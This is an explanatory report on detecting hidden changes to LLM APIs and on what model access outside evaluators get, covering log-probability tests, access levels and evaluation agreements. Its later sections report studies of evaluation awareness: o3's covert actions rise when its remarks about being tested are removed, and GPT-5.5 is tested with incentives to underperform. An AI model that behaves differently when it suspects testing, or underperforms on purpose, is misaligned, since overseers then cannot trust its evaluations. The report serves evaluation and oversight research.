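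All but three of the suspected changes affected models with published weights. Most of the endpoints served such models, but the rate was also higher for them, at about 1.1 changes per endpoint per year compared with 0.3 for closed models. Companies that host a model with published weights don't have to keep their version fixed. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

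### One token without log-probabilities

Most APIs don't return log-probabilities. For these, the same group developed B3IT (black-box border input tracking). *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. It also reads only one token per request, but it uses "border inputs", which are prompts for which the two most likely tokens have almost the same probability.

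A tie makes a low temperature useful. If the logits of the top two tokens differ by $d$ and the other tokens are negligible, the leading token has probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d/T}}$$

If two tokens are exactly tied, each has probability $p = 0.5$ at any temperature $T$. If an update then moves their logits apart by 0.05, the probability of the favoured token rises only to 0.51 at $T = 1$, which a tester would hardly notice, but to 0.993 at $T = 0.01$. If one token had already led by 2, it would win practically every draw at $T = 0.01$ before and after the update. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues prove more generally that, as the temperature approaches zero, the test's signal-to-noise ratio goes to infinity for almost any small change if there is a tie, and to zero if there isn't.

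To find border inputs, the tester sends a thousand or more very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that don't always produce the same token. Limited numerical precision creates some exact ties between top tokens, which would otherwise almost never happen, and random variation on the server can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model produces. B3IT uses the variation that logprob tracking averages out. On a server without this variation, temperature zero would presumably give the same token every time, and the search would find no border inputs.

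The tester samples each border input 50 times to record the model's normal behaviour. A later check takes three samples from each of five border inputs and measures how far the new output frequencies are from the old ones. The check uses several inputs because, when two outputs are equally likely, three samples from one input all match by chance a quarter of the time. The chance of this happening on all five inputs is about 1 in 1,000.

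On nine models and a wider range of changes than in the first TinyChange study, B3IT reached an AUROC of 0.9 at $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing, even when adapted to temperature zero, reached 0.61 at that price and 0.88 at $67 a year. For a single step of fine-tuning, B3IT's AUROC was 0.87. Overall, B3IT did nearly as well as logprob tracking, so carefully chosen prompts can largely make up for not having log-probabilities.

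But the method depends on finding border inputs. A search of 131 commercial endpoints found at least one on 73% of them with 1,000 prompts, and on 78% with 2,000 prompts and some paid reasoning tokens. Two endpoints wrote hidden reasoning before their visible answer, so the tester never saw the first token. The host also matters. An earlier search found border inputs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's API, but none in about 15,000 requests to the same model on Amazon Bedrock. Chauvin's *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* also reports that many endpoints in these searches behaved differently at a temperature of exactly zero than just above it, a difference that remains unexplained.

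B3IT also gives little information about the size of a change. Once a tie has broken, the same token comes up nearly every time, whether its logit leads by 0.05 or by 5. Because the old border inputs may no longer be ties, the tester may have to search for new ones. Logprob tracking still gives a usable measure of distance after a change, at least for the tokens on the list.

In a 23-day trial on 53 endpoints, B3IT found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public change log confirmed one of them. On 29 January 2026, the company had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B.

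### What an alarm can mean

A detected change can have many causes besides a replaced model. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) monitored endpoints by comparing samples of short responses to fixed prompts. When the system flagged a change at the provider Parasail in December 2025, the company confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. One of the 37 changes found by logprob tracking was probably also harmless. The returned tokens looked different but their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a small change in how the software converts tokens to text.

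The size of the difference is only a rough guide to its importance. Gao and colleagues compared the MMD with the difference in accuracy on programming problems across pairs of Llama endpoints and reference models, and found an R² of 0.39. Some pairs had a large MMD but similar accuracy, often because both were nearly always wrong, but in different ways. For example, one version of Llama 3.1 8B wrote incorrect code while another wrote gibberish.

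If an API calculates log-probabilities at $T = 1$, as Chauvin and colleagues assume, they don't change when the provider alters the default temperature or top-p, so logprob tracking can't detect the change. Users may notice it, and tests on sampled text can detect it, though not always quickly. Leshin and colleagues' system needed 18 rounds of 800 requests to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

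A tester who is looking for a replaced model has the opposite problem, because honest providers use different settings, and a test on text may flag them all. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses this for open models by scoring the API's text with the tester's own copy of the model. For each response it calculates

$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

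where $s_t$ is the negative log-probability of the token at position $t$, $H_t$ is its expected value (the entropy) and $\sigma_t^2$ is its variance. A high $z$ means that the model would have been unlikely to write the text. The method first finds the temperature at which the scores of all the responses centre on zero, which absorbs most of the effect of different settings. It then counts the responses with $z$ above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than honest settings would produce.

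This kept false alarms below 7% on each of 26 apparently honest endpoints. When a cheaper model was secretly used for 10% of 200 requests, the chance of detection ranged from 33% to 100% for the main substitutes. Model Equality Testing, adapted to allow for the same range of honest settings, never detected the substitution. But *API-TAIL* failed completely in one case, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform with default settings.

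Legitimate changes in settings can still make a model look like a different one. In an experiment in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a test designed to ignore such changes flagged 78% of real substitutions and only 8% of small temperature changes. However, it also flagged 61% of switches between low and high reasoning effort in the same model.

The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence that behaviour is unchanged. A test on the first token after the prompt "x" would miss a setting that only shortens long answers, or a separate filter that blocks certain requests. A provider could recognise the monitoring prompt and answer it from the old model. Even a successful test of the first token's main candidates would not show whether a harmful answer has gone from one in a million to one in a thousand.

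After an alarm, the tester has to repeat the behavioural tests to find out what changed. Amplifying the difference between the two versions would help, but it requires the logits of both, and the old version is often no longer on the API by then. The tester therefore usually has to compare the new results with responses and scores saved before the change.

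## What closed APIs withhold from evaluators

Outside testers usually use the same API as paying customers, and the provider decides how much of the output distribution the API returns. Some APIs add a short list of log-probabilities to each response, but most return only text. What a tester can conclude about a shallow change depends on whether the API returns log-probabilities and whether the tester can also query the model as it was before training.

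### What the documentation allows

OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference for one of the company's text interfaces, describes an option that returns the log-probability of every token the model writes. It can also return up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, though sometimes fewer than the tester requested. The option covers only the model's own output, so testers can't use it to submit a fixed answer and read its probability, which is the most efficient way to find a rare answer.

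Some of OpenAI's strongest models don't offer even this. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the log-probability settings from their requests unless they turn reasoning off, and some models don't allow that:

| Model | Can reasoning be turned off? | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | No | None |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | No | None |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Yes | Only with reasoning off |
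| GPT-6 Sol | Yes | Only with reasoning off |
| GPT-6 Luna | Yes | Only with reasoning off |

The guide does not cover GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's newer flagship. The restriction dates back to at least 2025, when Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, listed log-probabilities as unsupported for reasoning models.

Turning reasoning off is only a partial solution because it isn't the default. GPT-6.1 Terra, for example, reasons at medium effort unless the developer changes the setting. A model's answer can depend on the reasoning before it. Log-probabilities measured without reasoning may therefore reveal that a suppressed answer is still there, but not how often users would see it.

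OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) notes that GPT-6 Astra also accepts no custom temperature or top-p value, so a tester can't ask for greedy decoding or raise the temperature to make rare answers more common. B3IT, the change-detection method for APIs without log-probabilities, needs a temperature near zero, so it wouldn't work on this model either. Newer models also reject the setting that requests several responses at once, so each sample takes a separate request.

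The best evidence on other providers is older. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues tested endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models from over 60 providers, and found that 23% of those they could reach returned log-probabilities. These endpoints included all of xAI's models available there, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series and many open models, such as those in the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, Mistral and Gemma families. Their examples include no Claude or Gemini models, but the list is not complete.

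The 23% figure counts endpoints, and several hosts can serve the same open model, so it is weak evidence about the models most people use. The figure also predates the GPT-6 models. API limits matter less for open models, because anyone with suitable hardware can download the weights and read the whole distribution.

### An answer at rank 50

An example shows what a tester loses at each level. Suppose a developer has trained a model to forget a name. On a test question, the first token of the name now has a probability of 0.0005 and ranks 50th. The 20 most likely tokens have a total probability of 0.98, and the 20th has a probability of 0.002. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the rest of the name always follows its first token.

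If the API returns only text, the tester needs 5,990 responses for a 95% chance of seeing the name at least once. GPT-6.1 Sol costs $10 per million output tokens, so if each response uses 1,200 tokens, including reasoning, the test costs about $72 for one question and $72,000 for a set of 1,000. If further training halved the name's probability, the tester would need about 94,000 responses from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the 5% significance level. At the same price per response, this would cost about $2,300 for one question.

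Taking more samples won't reveal the name if the provider's top-p cutoff of 0.98 leaves only the 20 most likely tokens and the name isn't among them. Users wouldn't see the name under those settings either, but it could reappear if the provider loosened them or if someone worded the question differently.

Some useful results need only sampled text, including Leak@k and the statistical bound on the leak probability, which are both based on counts or scores of responses. If none of 5,990 responses contains the name, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the probability of a response containing it is at most 0.0005 under those settings. That supports a claim that the name is rare, but not that training removed it.

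If the name is missing from a list of the top 20 tokens, its probability can be no higher than the 20th token's, which is 0.002 here. The tester can't tell whether the true value is 0.0005 or one in a billion. If more training made the name 100 times less likely, the list would hardly change.

The limit can also be much looser than in this example. A short list is least informative when the model is most uncertain, because many tokens can then be nearly tied. The 21st token can have a probability of up to 1/21, or 4.8%. If the API returns only five tokens, the sixth can have a probability of up to 1/6, or 16.7%.

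Log-probabilities become more useful once the name has appeared in a sample. OpenAI's log-probability option returns a value for every token the model writes, including those outside the top 20, so the tester can read the first token's log-probability of −7.6 from one appearance. The values for the later tokens would show whether training had made only the start of the name unlikely. The tester can also estimate the branching factor for long responses.

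Through a closed API, a tester can't score text that the model didn't write. This rules out estimating the KL divergence between two models' responses, since one model has to score the other's text. It also rules out importance sampling, which needs the tested model's probability for responses from a less safe variant. The tester can still compare two versions at the first token after a fixed prompt, as logprob tracking does.

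A tester who can read the full logits on any text can get the name's log-probability in one forward pass. They can also score other wordings, calculate the exact entropy at each position, and check whether an old answer becomes likely again once its first few tokens are supplied.

A single model's logits can't show what training did. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.0005 to a name it was trained to forget. If the probability was 0.5 before unlearning, training made the name 1,000 times less likely, but if it was already 0.0005, training didn't change it. And if a control model retrained without the data also gives 0.0005, the name may be no more than a guess. To distinguish these cases, the tester needs the model from before training and, for unlearning, the control model.

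| What the tester can read | What becomes possible | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Leak rates, and upper limits on them | Answers too rare to sample |
| Text with top-20 log-probabilities | Exact probabilities of sampled responses, branching factor, first-token comparisons | Scoring a chosen answer, KL between whole responses, importance sampling |
| Full logits on any text | Log-probabilities of chosen answers, exact entropy | How far training moved the model |
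| The same for the model before training | KL in both directions, base rank, amplification | Knowledge that doesn't affect the output |

The knowledge in the last row may show up only after retraining, so a test for it requires permission to fine-tune the model.

### Three levels of access for evaluators

Providers worry that detailed outputs could expose trade secrets about a model's design and help competitors copy the model by training on them. These concerns are reasonable for an API that any customer can use, but they apply less strongly to a few vetted evaluators under contract. Several proposals from 2026 try to define what such evaluators should receive.

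Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three access levels. Each includes everything in the level before it:

| Level | Access to the model | Time |
|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Text and raw reasoning, checkpoints from different points in training, a version without harmlessness training, control over safety filters | At least 20 business days |
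| AL2, grey-box | Log-probabilities of output tokens, fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, choice of sampling method, the safety filters' responses | At least 20 business days |
| AL3, white-box | Full logits, activations and gradients, fine-tuning with a custom objective | More than 20 business days |

Even AL1 would improve on a public API by letting evaluators compare the released model with earlier versions. They would have to do so by sampling, so the costs in the earlier example would still apply. To measure what unlearning did, they would also need a checkpoint from just before it. With a checkpoint from months earlier, they couldn't separate the effect of unlearning from that of other training in between.

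AL2 adds log-probabilities, but Charnock and colleagues define these as the log-probabilities of output tokens, so a developer could meet the definition with an interface like OpenAI's, which can't score a supplied text. Full logits come only at AL3. For finding shallow changes, a function that scores supplied text would be more useful than a longer list of top tokens, and a developer could offer it without returning the whole distribution. AL2 does include fine-tuning access, which would let evaluators test whether a model quickly relearns facts it was supposed to have forgotten.

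Charnock and colleagues expect log-probabilities to give more precise results from fewer samples, which could partly make up for short evaluation periods. This is true when a model answers a multiple-choice question immediately, because reading the log-probabilities once replaces sampling many answers. It is much less true of reasoning models, because most of the uncertainty about their answers comes from the reasoning that precedes them.

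Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 within reach for the leading developers because it is unlikely to pose significant security risks, and they expect existing technical and legal safeguards to handle most of the remaining risk. They also describe it as the current state of the art, since companies have offered several of its parts before, including log-probabilities and fine-tuning. But companies often offered these features on older models, and an evaluator may not be able to get all of them for the newest one. They found no case of outside evaluators testing a closed model with white-box access.

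The level names don't have settled meanings yet. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, adopts the same three levels but puts logits at AL2 instead of AL3. It also moves raw reasoning from AL1 to AL2, and its list of access types doesn't include earlier checkpoints. An evaluator promised "AL2 access" would still have to ask whether it covers scoring and which versions of the model it includes.

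### What the EU Code of Practice asks

The European Commission published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. It sets out how developers that sign it can meet the AI Act's requirements, which include evaluating models that pose systemic risks. According to Hurel and colleagues, signatories commit to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". Where appropriate, this includes access to internal components and to versions without safety measures.

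According to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), an appendix to the Code lists logits, along with reasoning traces, activations and gradients, as part of adequate access for a developer's in-house evaluators. The appendix qualifies this list with the words "as appropriate". Charnock and colleagues point out that the Code also calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators without saying what this means in practice. A developer could therefore give logits to its own staff but only text to outside evaluators, and argue that this was appropriate for the test in question.

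The position on earlier versions is similar. Charnock and colleagues note that, for monitoring after release, the Code requires access to the versions with the fewest safety measures. They infer that signatories probably also have to provide checkpoints and variants for full evaluations. This is plausible, but a version with few safety measures is not always the released model's direct predecessor. If the developer trained it separately, a difference in log-probabilities could come from that training as well as from the missing safety measures.

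Charnock and colleagues read the Code as treating at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but evaluators have often had less. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is little time to sample thousands of responses to each question, especially if the API limits the number of requests.

### The case for white-box access

Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, argues for deeper access because of evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is being tested and may behave better as a result.

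In a joint project with OpenAI, researchers removed the reasoning model o3's remarks about being tested from its reasoning, and its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator can't run this experiment through an ordinary API, because it requires editing the model's reasoning and letting the model continue from there.

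Apollo also cites Anthropic's work on a model called Mythos Preview. Anthropic examined the model's internal state and found unspoken signs of evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for written remarks. An evaluator who read only the model's reasoning would therefore have missed most of these signs, although the figures depend on how well the internal measurements identify awareness.

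Apollo Research recommends that evaluators receive at least raw reasoning, fine-tuning access, model versions with fewer safety measures, and the model's activations. It also recommends that if a developer can suppress evaluation awareness in its own tests, outside evaluators should get an equivalent method. Its recommendations do not include logits, although the article notes that the Code lists them.

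Activations don't fully replace logits, because computing logits from activations also requires the model's output layer. Log-probabilities could also help with Apollo's own problem. Scoring the sentence "The user might be testing" at points in a model's reasoning doesn't require activations, but does require an API that can score supplied text.

Another of Apollo's recommendations may matter more for log-probability tests. Outside evaluators would get whatever kind of access a developer's internal evaluations relied on, unless the developer could show that this is unnecessary or that an alternative works as well. If a company used log-probabilities to show that unlearning had worked, outsiders could then repeat the measurement. The rule would not help if the company never made such a measurement. As an evaluator, Apollo would benefit from these rules, but the o3 experiment is good evidence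 that reading a model's responses is not always enough.

### What OpenAI's playbook offers

In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), published nine days after Apollo's article, OpenAI promises evaluators reasoning traces and "other intermediate artifacts" where they need them to assess deception, deliberate underperformance or evaluation awareness. Apollo and the nonprofit evaluator METR have used this access since GPT-5.

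The playbook does not mention logits, log-probabilities or earlier checkpoints. Its term "intermediate artifacts" could include them, but the glossary doesn't define it. Most of the advice is about the software around a model, such as its tools and memory, which can strongly affect how well the model does on long tasks.

Reasoning traces make some results easier to interpret. Apollo gave GPT-5.5 a reason to underperform by telling it that high scores might lead to unlearning or block its release. The model still answered correctly, but 52% of its reasoning traces in this test showed at least moderate signs that it suspected its alignment was being evaluated, compared with none in the control condition. Its good behaviour is therefore weaker evidence than it would seem from the scores alone.

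In its playbook, OpenAI asks evaluators to state exactly which claim a test supports. For a rare answer, a report based on sampled text could say that the forbidden answer did not appear in 6,000 responses. To claim that training had removed the answer, evaluators would need scores from both versions of the model and a control.

The other principle is to report the expected cost of a success as well as the success rate, because a low rate can still matter if repeated attempts are cheap. At a success probability of 0.0005, an attacker needs 2,000 attempts on average. At GPT-6.1 Sol's price and 1,200 tokens per response, those attempts would cost about $24.

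### Protecting the model during an evaluation

Hurel and colleagues look at the same problem from the developer's side. With support from Google, they drew on 39 experts from AI companies, evaluators, government and other organisations to rate how much each type of access adds to several security risks. They rated permission to change a model's internals as the most dangerous. For model theft, they rated reading the internals as high risk and ordinary queries as medium.

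These ratings put final text, raw reasoning and logits in a single category for queries, so they don't show how much risk logits add to text that customers can already buy. Hurel and colleagues describe the ratings as indicative and expect them to change as more evidence becomes public.

Proposed safeguards include an API limited to the agreed evaluation, credentials that expire automatically, reviews of evaluators' queries, and contracts that forbid evaluators from keeping data to train a copy of the model. Some of these could interfere with testing. A reviewer who sees the same question sent 6,000 times might suspect an attempt to copy the model, so the evaluator and the developer would need to agree on such tests in advance. Scoring with log-probabilities needs far fewer queries than sampling and would be easier to supervise.

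*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, an ICML 2026 paper, proposes running the model on confidential-computing hardware, which protects data while a program is using it. A standard interface would let evaluators take measurements without seeing the model's weights, and another system would control what information leaves the machine. The paper describes three setups that divide trust differently between the parties.

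Log-probability tests would suit such a design because their results are small. Scoring 1,000 forbidden answers under two versions of a model produces 2,000 numbers, while the full logits for a single 50-token answer, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, would be five million. A developer could release the scores and keep the rest internal. The hardware is ready for use, according to the paper, but the measuring interface is a design that has not yet been built or tested.

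### Evaluators inside the companies

Two agreements from late 2026 rely more on trust in particular people than on a special interface. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff members access similar to that of its own employees. It compared the six to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

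OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Employee-like access and an agreed scope could both include logits and earlier checkpoints, but neither phrase guarantees them. For example, Goodfire could use its amplification method at OpenAI only if the agreed scope covers the logits of the models before and after training.
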